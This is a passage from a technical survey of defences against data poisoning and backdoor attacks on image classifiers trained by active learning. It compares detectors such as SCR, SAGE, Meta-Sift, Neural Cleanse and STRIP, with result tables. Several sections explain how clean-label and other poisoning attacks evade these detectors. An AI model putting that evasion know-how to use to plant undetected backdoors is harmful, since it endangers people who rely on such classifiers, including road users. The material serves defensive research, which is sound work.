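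The method caught 799 of 800 poisoned images from one clean-label attack while removing 0.6 per cent of the clean images, and all 510 from another while removing 4.3 per cent. However, both were targeted attacks without a trigger. In one, the attacker alters a picture of a frog so that its features resemble those of a particular aeroplane, and a model trained on the picture then mistakes that aeroplane for a frog. The altered picture is correctly labelled "frog", but its neighbours in feature space are aeroplanes.

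A backdoor doesn't always produce this mismatch. Once a network has learned to use the sticker, a stickered speed-limit sign can have features close to those of other speed-limit signs, so the detector misses it. Peri and colleagues took their features from networks trained on clean data. An active learner could similarly use the model from before the new labels arrived, provided its original data were clean. That model might place a hard-to-classify stickered sign near signs from another class, but it might do the same with a foggy sign that has no sticker.

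The method also needs a large k, because clustered poisoned images can outvote the clean ones around them. Peri and colleagues recommend a k between one and two times the size of the largest class. The method became less reliable when the class surrounding the poison had fewer than about 70 per cent as many images as the others. Duplicating that class's images until the sizes matched largely solved the problem. Active learning often selects more images from some classes than others, so an operator would probably need this correction.

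### Results on clean-label backdoors

Some detectors do well against older clean-label attacks. In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) tested four detectors on CIFAR-10, using Turner and colleagues' method to poison 150 images, about 3 per cent of the target class. SCAn also looks for two groups within a class, and SPECTRE is a refined version of spectral signatures.

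| Detector | Poison removed | Clean images removed | Attack success after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 93.6% |
| Spectral signatures | 94.4% | 4.2% | 40.8% |
| Activation clustering | 33.3% | 1.0% | 62.2% |
| SCAn | 66.7% | 4.0% | 32.9% |
| SPECTRE | 100% | 0.2% | 1.6% |

Spectral signatures failed to remove about 8 of the 150 poisoned images, and the attack still succeeded 41 per cent of the time. The figures are averages over three runs, so activation clustering may have caught all the poison in one run and none in the other two. When the researchers doubled the poison to 300 images, all four detectors removed all of it.

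These results somewhat favour the defender. Qi and colleagues based the number of images to remove on the true amount of poison, which an operator would not know. They also trained models with and without random changes to the images, such as flips, and reported whichever gave the better defence.

Spectral signatures did much worse in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), whose clean-label attack keeps the trigger out of the training images. The defence was given the target class and flagged 135 images, enough to include all 100 poisoned ones. For most pairs of classes it caught none of them, although picking 135 images at random would have caught at least 15 on average. The features of the poisoned and clean images overlapped too much for the defence to separate them.

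Zeng and colleagues tested five scores on the related task of choosing images that are probably clean. They poisoned 10 per cent of one CIFAR-10 class, then took the 100 images in that class that each score rated least suspicious. A random choice of 100 would include 10 poisoned images on average.

| Score | Turner and colleagues' attack | *Narcissus* | Targeted attack, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
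| Distance from the class's average image | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| Distance from a typical image reconstructed from the model | 8 | 100 | 27 |
| Spectral signature | 17 | 6 | 13 |
| Loss early in training | 8 | 18 | 8 |
| Influence on the image's own loss | 0 | 12 | 8 |

Every score except the first was worse than random choice on at least one attack. On *Narcissus*, one score selected only poisoned examples. The best score for one attack was often poor for another, and an operator does not know which attack to expect.

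The spectral result for Turner and colleagues' attack does not necessarily contradict the 94 per cent removal rate in Qi and colleagues' test. One test removed the highest-scoring images and the other kept the lowest-scoring ones, and a score that is useful at one end of its range can mislead at the other. The second test also had over three times as much poison.

Zeng and colleagues' own method, Meta-Sift, assumes that a model trained on clean images will do badly on poisoned ones. It learns to divide the data so that a model trained on one part has a high loss on the other. In the same CIFAR-10 tests, it chose 1,000 images, 100 from each class, none of them poisoned. It still succeeded when the researchers poisoned 40 per cent of the class, but at 50 per cent it let in 19 to 29 poisoned images per 100 for the three clean-label attacks.

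Meta-Sift selects a small clean set for other defences to use, rather than cleaning the whole dataset. Its selection is reliable only up to about 5 per cent of the data, which is too little to train a good model. The researchers also tried to fool it by adding noise to the poison, but failed. The noise cut the success rate of *Narcissus* from 100 per cent to below 10, however, so the test is only weak evidence that no clean-label attack can evade Meta-Sift and still work.

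### Attacks that keep poison from standing out

Qi and colleagues also designed two attacks to keep poisoned images from forming a separate group. They put the trigger on images from many classes, mislabelled some as the target class and left the rest correctly labelled. To fit both sets, the model has to use the image's ordinary features as well as the trigger. The triggers in the training images are weaker and more varied than the one the attacker uses on the finished model.

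On CIFAR-10, spectral signatures removed only 13 per cent of the mislabelled poison from the first attack and 10 per cent from the second, and activation clustering removed none from either. SPECTRE, which had caught all of Turner and colleagues' poison, removed 7 per cent from the first attack and none from the second. Both attacks still succeeded at least 62 per cent of the time after each of the four defences.

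Independent annotators would not give the poison its wrong labels, so these attacks would not work against them unchanged. An outsider could try combining clean-label poison in the target class with stickered images from other classes, all correctly labelled. Qi and colleagues did not test this combination, and the images from other classes would probably weaken the backdoor. In their attack, raising the number of correctly labelled trigger images from none to 450 reduced the success rate from 89 to 57 per cent.

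The evasion also depended on the network. When the network was VGG-16 instead, spectral signatures removed more than half of the poison from both attacks. Clean and poisoned images therefore do not always separate in feature space, but an attacker may find it difficult to prevent separation on a network they have not seen.

### When poison is half of a class

In *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, Tamang (2026) tested both methods on CIFAR-10 with a patch trigger and wrong labels. The spectral ranking score is the chance that a random poisoned image ranks as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing gives 0.5.

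| Poison in the target class | Caught by clustering | Spectral ranking score | Highest possible ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 92% | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| 33% | 96% | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| 50% | 0% | 0.55 | 0.78 |

The last column is calculated from Tamang's method, which ranks images only within their own class. Clean classes also have highly ranked images, so even perfect detection in the target class cannot give a score of 1. Both detectors worked well until poisoned images made up half of the target class. At that level, the attack succeeded 97 per cent of the time.

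Clustering flagged nothing at that level, probably because Tamang had set it to ignore groups larger than 35 per cent of a class. Without such a limit, clustering would flag one of the two groups in every clean class. Tamang does not explain why the spectral score fell, but the formula suggests a reason. In the sticker example, if half of the signs have the sticker, the mean is 5 and every sign scores 25, with or without the sticker.

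### Removing the samples the loop wants

A filter that removes unusual images may discard many of the uncertain ones that the operator has just paid to label.

Deep k-nearest neighbours removes labels that disagree with what the model has already learned, and these labels are often the most useful for improving it. The model gave photograph C from the first example a 0.50 probability of being a stop sign and 0.49 of being a speed-limit sign. Suppose 50 of its 100 nearest neighbours are stop signs, 49 are speed-limit signs and one is a yield sign. If an annotator correctly labels the photograph "speed limit", the method will remove it, though it would have kept it if the correct label had been "stop".

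The number of clean images lost could be large compared with the labelling budget. In Qi and colleagues' test, spectral signatures removed 4.2 per cent of the clean images. At that rate, an operator with 50,000 older images and 1,000 newly labelled ones would lose about 2,100. About 42 of those would be new if the losses were spread evenly, but the detector could remove all 1,000 new images without exceeding that total.

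Some evidence suggests that spectral signatures can cope with variety within a class. Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into one class, and the method still removed nearly all the dirty-label poison. But cats and dogs each made up half of the clean images, whereas a few foggy signs form a small group, much as poison does.

In Tamang's tests on clean data, clustering flagged 1,731 and 1,499 of 50,000 CIFAR-10 images in two training runs and none in three others that differed only in their random seeds. An active learner retrains every round, so similar false alarms could appear in one round and disappear in the next.

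Running the detector after retraining may reduce the conflict. Before retraining, a foggy sign and a poisoned sign can both look unusual because the model recognises neither. Afterwards, the model may group the foggy sign with other speed-limit signs by its shape but recognise the poisoned one by its sticker. The operator would need to avoid deploying the retrained model, or using it to select more images, until the check was complete.

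### Which data to check

In the simulated loop described earlier, about 45 of the first 100 selected images were poisoned, all in one target class. If the other 55 were spread evenly over ten classes, the target class would receive 5.5 clean images, and about 89 per cent of its new images would be poisoned.

An outlier filter could then remove the clean images instead of the poisoned ones. The sticker feature from before now has a mean of about 8.9, so stickered signs score (10 − 8.9)², or about 1.2, and ordinary signs score about 79. Activation clustering would also treat the clean images as suspicious, because they are the smaller group. Removing them would raise the poisoned share of the class from 89 to 100 per cent.

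Fifty images are also too few for a reliable spectral test. Tran and colleagues' proof requires the number of images, n, to be proportional to d log n / ε, where d is the number of features and ε is the fraction of images poisoned. For a network with 64 features, that is roughly 2,000 images even if a quarter are poisoned, assuming the unspecified constant is 1.

The operator could instead check the new images together with older ones. The following figures assume that later batches contain no poison and add ten images to each class:

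| Data checked in the target class | Poisoned share | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| New batch only | 89% | The filter may remove the clean images |
| All new labels after five rounds | 50% | Detection may fail, and the model has already trained on the poison |
| All new labels after ten rounds | 32% | Poison is now a minority, but it has influenced ten rounds |
| New batch and 400 older images | 10% | The detector may mistake any difference between old and new data for poison |
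| Whole accumulated class, about 5,000 images | 0.9% | The signal is weak, and removal may cost many clean images |

When the whole class is checked, the assumption that most images are clean holds again, but the trigger is harder to find. In the sticker example, the poison adds only about 0.9 to the variance, compared with 9 when it makes up a tenth of the images. Ordinary differences in lighting or angle could easily hide such a small increase.

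Removal also discards many clean images. An operator who allowed for up to 5 per cent poison would discard 375 images from each class of 5,000, or 3,750 across ten classes, and at most 45 of them would be poisoned.

Better detectors may work even when the poisoned share is this small. In one of Qi and colleagues' tests, SPECTRE removed 84 per cent of 50 poisoned images that made up about 1 per cent of their class, and the attack's success rate fell from 70 to 9 per cent. But those images had wrong labels and a blended trigger.

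Mixing the new batch with a few hundred older images brings the proportion of poison into the range where Tamang's detectors worked well. But the new images may also differ from the old ones because of a new camera or a different season. In the simulated loops, the researchers had blurred or otherwise corrupted every image in the pool, so even the clean new images would have stood out. The detector might flag nearly the whole batch. Removing the flagged images would then discard only five or six clean images from the target class, but every image removed from the other nine classes would be clean.

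None of these detector studies used an active learning loop, so the trade-offs in the table are calculated. Those trade-offs still suggest doing the label count described earlier before running an outlier filter, because the count does not depend on most images in a class being clean.

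## Detector benchmarks with a small verified set

A detector with a verified set can compare suspect images with images confirmed as clean. An outlier filter can only compare the suspect images with one another, so it needs most of a class to be clean. Detectors that use a verified set have produced the best published results on clean-label poison, but someone has to verify the images first, and people are bad at recognising poison by eye.

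### Rebuilding an image from clean references

Clean images of the same class can differ a great deal. A foggy speed-limit sign may be further from the average speed-limit sign than one with a sticker is. SCR, which Yang and colleagues published in November 2026, therefore makes a separate comparison for every image:

1. Extract features. The operator trains a network on the suspect data and uses it to calculate the features, h, of every suspect image and every clean reference.
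2. Rebuild. For each suspect image, SCR finds the mixture of clean references with the same label that comes closest to h. The weights in the mixture cannot be negative and must add up to 1, and a penalty discourages relying on a single reference.
3. Subtract. The residual, r, is h minus the rebuilt features. It contains whatever the clean references cannot explain.
4. Look for a shared shift. In each class, SCR fits a statistical model in which some residuals scatter around zero and the others around a common point, u.
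5. Screen the classes. The strength of the shift is U = ‖u‖/√d, where d is the number of features. A class is suspicious if its U is above the median for all classes by more than ten times the median deviation.
6. Flag images. In a suspicious class, each image scores s = r·u/‖u‖, which measures how far its residual extends in the direction of the shift. The threshold comes from the scores of the clean references, each rebuilt from the others. With 30 references, it is about 2.5 standard deviations above their average.

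Suppose there are only two features, fog and sticker, and two clean references, a clear sign at (0, 0) and a foggy one at (10, 0). A stickered sign in moderate fog is at (6, 4). Ignoring the penalty, the closest mixture is 40 per cent clear sign and 60 per cent foggy sign, at (6, 0), so the residual is (0, 4) and contains only the sticker. A clean sign in thicker fog, at (9, 0), has no residual. If SCR subtracted the average reference, (5, 0), the clean sign would have a residual of (4, 0), the same length as the sticker's residual of (0, 4).

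Yang and colleagues tested this simpler version on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. With the average reference, the share of poisoned images found fell to 91, 77 and 44 per cent, respectively. Scoring images by residual size alone found 70, 16 and 25 per cent. An unusual unpoisoned image can also have a large residual, but that residual is less likely to point in the same direction as many others.

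### What SCR found and what it discarded

The full method found over 99.5 per cent of the poison on average on each dataset, with false alarms on under 2 per cent of clean images. It found at least 98 per cent in each of 30 tests. On CIFAR-100, the next best detector averaged 69 per cent. SCR flagged nothing in the three original datasets, which contained no poison. Removing the flagged images and retraining brought the average attack success rate below 1 per cent. Removing the same number of images at random from each class left it between 60 and 94 per cent.

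These results used 30 clean references per class, and adding more improved detection little. That is 300 images for CIFAR-10, but 3,000 for CIFAR-100 and 6,000 for Tiny ImageNet, which is 6 per cent of each of those two datasets. For the 43 classes of German traffic signs, an operator would need 1,290.

Despite its low false alarm rate, SCR also discarded a large share of the clean images in one class. The BAAT attack uses an attribute of the picture as its trigger and varies it from image to image. In a CIFAR-10 test with 500 BAAT images, only the target class failed the screening. SCR wrongly flagged 2.44 per cent of the 49,500 clean images, or about 1,200. All of them must have come from the target class, which had 4,500 clean images, so SCR discarded more than a quarter of that class's clean images.

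The threshold should have flagged only about 1 per cent of them. A likely reason is that SCR calculates the direction of the shift from the suspect images, so that direction partly reflects peculiarities of those images that the references do not share. Yang and colleagues give this explanation for why false alarms rose to between 47 and 63 per cent when they skipped the class screening.

### Weaker backdoors and confusion training

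Yang and colleagues tested only attacks that succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time. On CIFAR-10, four of the twelve attacks were clean-label. On the two larger datasets, three of these four were too weak to qualify, leaving only BAAT. In every clean-label test, at least 10 per cent of the target class was poisoned.

The backdoors in simulated active learning were often weaker. The tuned stripe attack on CIFAR-10 succeeded less than half the time, so it would not have qualified for SCR's tests. If a network relies less on a trigger, the trigger probably changes the network's features less, and the shared shift may be too small for the screening to flag the class. SCR would then keep every poisoned image in that class. A weak backdoor does less harm, but a classifier that misreads four in ten stop signs with stickers on them is still dangerous. Later rounds could also strengthen the backdoor.

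*Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) introduced another method, confusion training, which has detected a weaker clean-label backdoor. It trains a network on the suspect data together with clean images that have random wrong labels. The wrong labels change at every step and strongly influence training, so the network cannot learn to recognise signs by their shape. None of the clean images has a sticker, so the network can still learn that the sticker means "speed limit". The operator then removes the suspect images whose labels the network still predicts correctly.

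On German traffic signs, the stripe attack succeeded 53 per cent of the time without a defence. Confusion training found all of the poisoned images and wrongly flagged 0.5 per cent of the clean ones, while SPECTRE found 39 per cent of the poisoned images. The researchers normally used 2,000 clean images, which did not need labels. With 250 on CIFAR-10, confusion training found at least 84 per cent of the poisoned images in each attack, but wrongly flagged up to 21 per cent of the clean images.

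Yang and colleagues later compared confusion training and SPECTRE with SCR. These are the shares of clean-label poison found on CIFAR-10:

| Attack | Share of target class poisoned | SPECTRE | Confusion training | SCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripe signal | 10% | 99.8% | 99.4% | 100% |
| Turner and colleagues' attack | 10% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| BAAT | 10% | 97.0% | 100% | 100% |
| COMBAT, a trained trigger generator | 50% | 37.5% | 90.8% | 99.96% |

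The researchers gave SPECTRE an advantage in this comparison by supplying the target class and the number of poisoned images. All three methods did well on the two older attacks, so those results are weak evidence of which would work best against a difficult one. On Tiny ImageNet, confusion training detected none of the BAAT poison, while SCR detected all of it.

### Adding a few verified poisons

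A detector that has only clean references must treat any departure from them as suspicious. SAGE, which Han and colleagues published in October 2026, also uses images that an expert has confirmed as poisoned. Its standard verified set for CIFAR-10 has only 22 images: two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two poisoned ones.

A set this small cannot train a classifier. SAGE instead uses a feature extractor trained on CIFAR-100, which learns to place images of the same class close together. It then compares each suspect image with the 22 verified ones and estimates the probability of poison as

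ĝ = Σ exp(τ·simⱼ) gⱼ / Σ exp(τ·simⱼ).

Here simⱼ is the similarity between the suspect image and verified image j, and gⱼ is 1 if image j is poisoned and 0 if it is clean. The number τ, learned along with the extractor, controls how much more the closest images count. SAGE removes the suspect image if ĝ is at least 0.5.

Suppose a suspect image has a similarity of 0.9 to both verified poisons, 0.7 to the two clean images of its class and 0.2 to the other 18 clean images. With τ = 13, a typical value in the researchers' tests, each poison counts e^(13 × 0.2), or about 13, times as much as each clean image of the class. The estimate is 0.93, so SAGE removes the image. If all four similarities were 0.7, the estimate would be just under 0.5 and SAGE would keep the image. SAGE could therefore remove an unpoisoned image that looks a little more like the verified poisons than like the two clean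 images of its class.

Han and colleagues first tested SAGE on targeted attacks, which have no trigger. On CIFAR-10, it found at least 480 of 500 poisoned images on average and removed no more than 2 per cent of the training data, though 35 to 51 per cent of the removed images were clean. After this removal, the attacks succeeded in at most 5 per cent of trials. On Tiny ImageNet, SAGE found only about half of the poisoned images, but this still cut the number of successful attacks from six in 20 trials to two.

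The results on backdoors were weaker. In each of these attacks on CIFAR-10, 10 per cent of the target class was poison. The last three are versions of Nguyen and colleagues' attack.

| Attack | Success without a defence | After SPECTRE | After confusion training | After SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Narcissus* | 91% | 12% | 10% | 13% |
| Patch on hard images | 90% | 90% | 81% | 27% |
| Blended pattern on hard images | 94% | 56% | 57% | 46% |
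| Stripe signal on hard images | 94% | 76% | 76% | 34% |

SAGE did best on all three attacks that used hard images, but it had two verified poisons and the other detectors had none. With SAGE, the attacks still succeeded on 27 to 46 per cent of triggered images. Another detector, FLARE, reduced the success rate of all four attacks to about 10 per cent or less, but the retrained model then classified only about half of ordinary images correctly.

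The stripe results matter most for active learning. In Yang and colleagues' tests, SPECTRE and confusion training each found over 99 per cent of the stripe poison, also with 10 per cent of the class poisoned. When another team put the stripes on hard images, the attack survived both defences three times in four. The two teams' experiments also differed in other ways, so the choice of images may not explain the whole gap. But uncertainty-based selection sends hard images to annotators, and SCR's tests did not include an attack that selects naturally hard images.

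The clean examples in the verified set must also be spread evenly across the classes. When Han and colleagues drew them at random, SAGE wrongly removed about 1,500 to 2,200 clean images, compared with about 200 when every class had the same number of examples. An operator who verified only images from recent batches could easily end up with an uneven set, because uncertainty-based selection favours some classes.

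The researchers suggest that an attacker could make the poisoned images less alike, so that two examples no longer represent the rest. This would probably weaken the attack, but they did not test this idea. They also warn that the extractor may work less well on images unlike those in CIFAR-100, such as medical scans.

### The cost of finding two poisoned images

If 1 per cent of the data is poisoned, an expert who makes no mistakes would have to inspect about 200 images to find two poisoned ones. An inspector who caught 14 per cent of clean-label poison, the upper limit for the professionals in the test described earlier, would have to inspect about 1,430. At those professionals' false alarm rate, this inspector would also flag about 130 clean images and could not tell which two of the flagged images were poisoned.

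Active learning can make the search much easier. In the calculated first batch described earlier, 45 of 100 images were poisoned, so an expert would find two after checking four or five images on average. The expert would still need a reliable way to recognise them, such as enlarging the images or tracing where they came from.

Choosing clean references by eye has the opposite problem, because a poisoned image may look clean. Suppose 10 per cent of the target class is poisoned, and an operator takes 30 of its images that an ordinary inspector has approved. About 9.5 per cent of the approved images would be poisoned, so the chance that all 30 are clean is about 5 per cent. If 1 per cent of the class were poisoned, the chance would be about 75 per cent.

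### One poisoned image among a hundred

Zeng and colleagues measured how well five defences work when their trusted set contains poisoned examples. Four of the tests used backdoors with wrong labels, and the fifth used ordinary labelling errors.

| Defence | Trusted set | Bad images added | Result with a clean set | Result with the bad images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector, which flags poisoned images | 100 | 1 | 99.95% of poison caught | 3.11% caught |
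| MNTD, which judges whether a model has a backdoor | 1,000 | 10 | Ranking score 0.999 | 0.628 |
| Neural Cleanse, which repairs a model | 1,000 | 30 | Attack succeeds 19% of the time | 63% |
| I-BAU, which repairs a model | 1,000 | 8 | Attack succeeds 13% of the time | 82% |
| MW-Net, which trains despite wrong labels | 100 | 20 | Accuracy 91% | 82% |

The frequency detector, which looks for traces of a trigger in an image's frequencies, became almost useless after a single mistake, on a measure where guessing would have caught 50 per cent. I-BAU failed at a similar level of contamination, with eight bad images in 1,000. MW-Net lost only about 9 points of accuracy when 20 of its 100 trusted images were mislabelled.

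If a stickered sign at (5, 4) were mistakenly included among the clean references in the fog example, SCR could use it to rebuild the suspect sign at (6, 4). The part of the residual due to the sticker would then shrink from 4 to about 0.5. The penalty and the other references would reduce this effect in practice. Yang and colleagues did not report a test with contaminated references, and Han and colleagues say that they did not test SAGE with any poison among its clean examples.

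### Finding clean images automatically

Zeng and colleagues' Meta-Sift, described earlier, can choose the trusted images without relying on people. A small network gives each image a weight, v, between 0 and 1, based on the classifier's current loss on it. The classifier learns mainly from images with high weights. The weighting network then changes its weights to increase

Σ (1 − vᵢ) Lᵢ,

where Lᵢ is the classifier's loss on image i. Images that the classifier cannot predict from the rest of the data therefore end up with low weights. Training stops after two passes through the data, while most images still have high weights. The operator repeats the process five times, scores randomly cropped, rotated, flipped and blurred copies of the images, and keeps those with the highest average weight in each class.

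The researchers also tested Meta-Sift on traffic signs, celebrity faces and three sets of ten ImageNet classes. It chose 1,000 images each time, and none were poisoned by any of the attacks that had worked. On CIFAR-10, this held even when only 1 per cent of the target class was poisoned. In a test with a patch trigger, the frequency detector caught 89 per cent of the poisoned images whether its trusted images came from Meta-Sift or were known to be clean. With trusted images picked at random from the suspect data, it caught 45 per cent.

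These results may not apply to every clean-label attack. A classifier trained on clean data will have a high loss on a stop sign labelled "speed limit", but it may easily recognise a real speed-limit sign with a small sticker. The three clean-label attacks in the tests all altered the whole image in ways that could mislead a classifier, rather than just adding a sticker or stripes.

Meta-Sift may also choose images that are too easy. A clean but foggy sign can have a high loss, so the trusted images are likely to include few of them. This would suit some defences, but SCR needs foggy references to account for clean foggy signs. Meta-Sift's limit of about 5 per cent of the data is slightly below the share SCR used on its two larger datasets.

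The safest reference images come from a source the attacker cannot reach. Qi and colleagues suggest that operators take and label some photographs themselves. Images collected before outsiders could contribute may also work, if the operator has good records of where they came from.

### Asking people to name groups of images

*Just a little human intelligence feedback!* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes LABOR, a method that uses human judgement without a verified set. LABOR sorts the images into groups by appearance, ignoring the labels. A person looks at up to 20 images from each group and names the group's class. LABOR then trains an ordinary classifier on the labelled data and removes every image whose predicted class differs from the class the person gave its group.

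People need to look at very few images. If 80 per cent of a group belongs to one class, most of a random sample of 15 will belong to that class 99.6 per cent of the time. On CIFAR-10 with 1 per cent dirty-label poison, LABOR cut the attack's success rate from almost 100 per cent to 12 per cent. But it removed 5,253 images when only 500 were poisoned, because the grouping was right only 82.5 per cent of the time.

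LABOR does not work on clean-label poison, as Luo and colleagues acknowledge. It keeps a stickered speed-limit sign because the sign belongs in the speed-limit group and the classifier also predicts "speed limit". The people in this method do a quicker version of a label check, so LABOR would add little protection in active learning, where annotators have already labelled each selected image. It would probably also remove many of the uncertain images.

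### When honest data change

Clean references can also go out of date. If a city replaces its street cameras, the new photographs may have different colours and sharpness from every reference. A detector could then mistake the change of camera for a trigger. This prediction is based on how each detector works, as none of the studies in this section tested such drift.

For SCR, the effect depends on how many classes change. If a country introduces a new design of speed-limit sign, only the images in that class will shift together. The class will fail the screening, and SCR may remove most of the new signs because they differ from the old references.

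A new camera could hide poison because it affects every class. Suppose the strength of the shift is normally about 0.10, with a median deviation of 0.01, and poison raises it to 0.30 in the target class. That class scores (0.30 − 0.10)/0.01 = 20, well above the limit of 10. If the new camera adds 0.30 to both the typical strength and the target class's strength, but affects the other classes unevenly, the median deviation might grow to 0.05. The target class would then score (0.60 − 0.40)/0.05 = 4, and SCR would keep all the poison.

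SAGE could also mistake clean photographs from the new camera for poisons if both verified poisons came from that camera and the clean examples came from the old one. Confusion training would have trouble too, because wrong labels on old photographs might not stop the network from learning to recognise signs in new ones. Qi and colleagues saw false alarms when they used only 250 clean images, and they similarly explain that those images represented the clean data too poorly.

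An operator could test for drift by photographing some signs with the new camera and running the detector on the photographs. If it flags them, the camera may also be causing its other alarms. The operator can then add the photographs to the verified set without checking them by eye for tampering.

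## Tests of trigger search, input filtering and image purification

The detectors described so far mostly compare the features of images, so they can confuse poison with unusual clean images. Other defences look for the trigger itself or try to destroy it. Depending on the method, they assume that the trigger is small, that it dominates the rest of the image, or that it is too fragile to survive when the image is regenerated. Researchers developed these methods mainly against dirty-label attacks, and there are few results on correctly labelled poison.

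### Searching the model for a trigger

If a road-sign classifier has learned that a yellow sticker means "speed limit", a small change is enough to turn any photograph into a speed-limit sign. Turning any photograph into a yield sign should take a much larger change. Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse* (2019), used this difference to test a trained model:

1. Search. For each class t, find a pattern Δ and a mask m that send clean images to that class. The mask has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, and the altered image is x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ. A value of 0 leaves the pixel alone and 1 replaces it.
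2. Shrink. Minimise ℓ(t, f(x′)) + λ|m| over the clean images, where ℓ is the model's error when the answer should be t, and |m| is the sum of the mask values. The search adjusts λ so that the pattern still works on over 99 per cent of the images.
3. Compare. Calculate each class's anomaly index, |size − median| / (1.4826 × MAD), where the size is |m| and MAD is the median distance of the sizes from their median. A class is suspicious if its pattern is smaller than the median and its index is above 2.

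Suppose the median pattern size across 43 road-sign classes is 65 pixels and the formula's denominator is 13. If the speed-limit pattern has only 16 pixels, its index is (65 − 16)/13, or about 3.8.

All six backdoored models in the tests had an index above 3, and the matching clean models were below 2. The attacks succeeded over 95 per cent of the time. In a face recogniser with 1,283 classes, the method also flagged 23 clean classes. A classifier with only three classes would give the method too few trigger sizes to compare.

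The method fails when the trigger is large. On traffic-sign images of 32 by 32 pixels, it stopped working when the square trigger was larger than 14 by 14. It also has trouble with triggers that work only on some classes, such as a sticker that affects stop signs but not yield signs. The operator can search every pair of classes separately, but this multiplies the work by the number of classes.

Many clean-label triggers are faint patterns across the whole image. They do not automatically escape detection, because faint changes also add to |m|. Shifting a mid-grey pixel by 10 of 255 brightness levels requires a mask that mixes in about 8 per cent black or white. Over 1,024 pixels, this adds up to an |m| of about 80, roughly the same as replacing a 9 by 9 patch.

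A weak backdoor is harder to find. If the trigger works on only half of the images, the search has to enlarge or strengthen it to make it work on 99 per cent of them, and the result may be no smaller than the patterns for clean classes. *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026) reports that Neural Cleanse identified the target class of backdoors with high success rates but could not distinguish models with low-success backdoors from clean models. Neural Cleanse might therefore miss the weaker backdoors seen in simulated active learning.

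Neural Cleanse can miss even a strong clean-label backdoor. Xiang and colleagues ran it on three models attacked with their invisible trigger, and it flagged none of them. This is probably because Neural Cleanse looks for one pattern that works on all images, while the trigger alters a generative model's internal representation, so the pixel changes differ from image to image. The researchers poisoned generated training images and did not use active learning.

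### Showing people the model's mistakes

People can also search a model for triggers. Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020), in *Poisoned Classifiers Are Not Only Backdoored, They Are Fundamentally Broken*, altered test images until the classifier gave a wrong answer. With an ordinary classifier, such changes usually look like meaningless noise, so the researchers put a denoiser in front of the classifier and combined its answers over many noisy copies of each image. This made the changes easier to interpret. When the classifier was backdoored, the altered images often contained dense patches of colour related to the trigger.

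Fifteen people with a computer science background, but no familiarity with backdoors, each judged 50 classifiers after seeing ten examples with the answers. They worked in three groups of five:

| What participants saw | Classifiers judged correctly |
|---|---|
| Altered images from the smoothed classifier | 89% |
| Altered images from the original classifier | 68% |
| Maps of the pixels that mattered most in clean images | 52% |

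The first two groups could also cut out a suspicious patch, paste it onto other images and see whether the predictions changed. In the most successful group, these patches worked 97 per cent of the time on backdoored classifiers and 6 per cent on clean ones. Each group had only five people, so the exact accuracies are uncertain, but the gap between 89 and 52 per cent is large.

These participants examined what the classifier had learned from all of its training data, whereas annotators look at one training image at a time. Correct labels on the poisoned images would therefore not have been enough to hide the backdoor.

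The researchers' own tests support this. They applied the method to classifiers attacked with Turner and colleagues' clean-label attack and with the hidden-trigger attack that spectral signatures mostly missed. The patches they made worked 68 to almost 100 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the original triggers. However, the researchers already knew what backdoors look like, and all the triggers were coloured patches. Sun and colleagues say that the method does not directly apply to warping or blended patterns.

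### Testing one image at a time

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, assume that a trigger dominates whatever else is in the picture. They blend the suspect image with N randomly chosen clean images and average the entropy of the predictions:

H = −(1/N) Σₙ Σₖ pₙₖ log₂ pₙₖ,

where pₙₖ is the probability of class k for blend n. If a stop sign without a sticker is blended with various other signs, the model might give the three classes probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, an entropy of 1.36. With the sticker, it might keep answering "speed limit" with a probability of 0.98, an entropy of about 0.16. The operator sets the threshold from clean images, for example so that 1 per cent of them fall below it.

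At that threshold, STRIP caught every triggered image in the CIFAR-10 and traffic-sign tests. It still missed only 0.1 per cent when the trigger was 90 per cent transparent, so STRIP can detect even a faint trigger if the model has learned it well. These were dirty-label attacks with success rates close to 100 per cent. Gao and colleagues warn that STRIP may miss a trigger that works only on certain classes.

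Cognitive distillation makes a different assumption, that a few pixels decide the model's answer when a trigger is present. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Cognitive Backdoor Patterns within an Image*, search for the smallest part of an image that preserves the model's output. They find the mask m that minimises

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖₁ + α‖m‖₁ + β TV(m), where x′ = m·x + (1 − m)·δ.

The random colour δ replaces the pixels that the mask removes. The first term keeps the output the same, the second keeps the mask small, and the third, total variation (TV), keeps the mask smooth. On a clean image, the mask usually covers much of the object, so an image with an unusually small mask is suspicious.

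This can work even when a trigger covers the whole picture, because the model may use only part of it. The researchers cut eight such triggers to about 40 per cent of the image, and the attacks remained nearly as successful.

They also compared the two methods on two clean-label attacks on CIFAR-10. They poisoned 5 per cent of the training set, which is half of the target class. The table gives ranking scores, where random guessing would again score 0.5.

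| Attack | Images tested | STRIP | Cognitive distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turner and colleagues' attack | Training | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Turner and colleagues' attack | Test | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| Stripe signal | Training | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| Stripe signal | Test | 0.57 | 0.91 |

STRIP was barely better than guessing at recognising stripes on test images. Stripes work well on a single image but probably lose their influence when another picture covers them. Cognitive distillation did much better but still raised many false alarms. With one of the five networks, its average precision on striped training images was only 0.34, so about a third of its flags were correct, averaged across thresholds.

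A more recent clean-label attack, described in *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (2026), also evades STRIP. Its backdoor stays dormant until the operator makes the model unlearn certain training images. On CIFAR-10 and ten ImageNet classes, triggered images did not show the low entropy that STRIP uses to detect them, either before or after the backdoor became active.

Cognitive distillation may also flag clean images that the model classifies by a natural shortcut. Huang and colleagues applied it to celebrity photographs and found that a gender classifier relied heavily on blond hair and make-up. Such a flag would be useful to the operator but would not be evidence of an attack.

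### Regenerating the images

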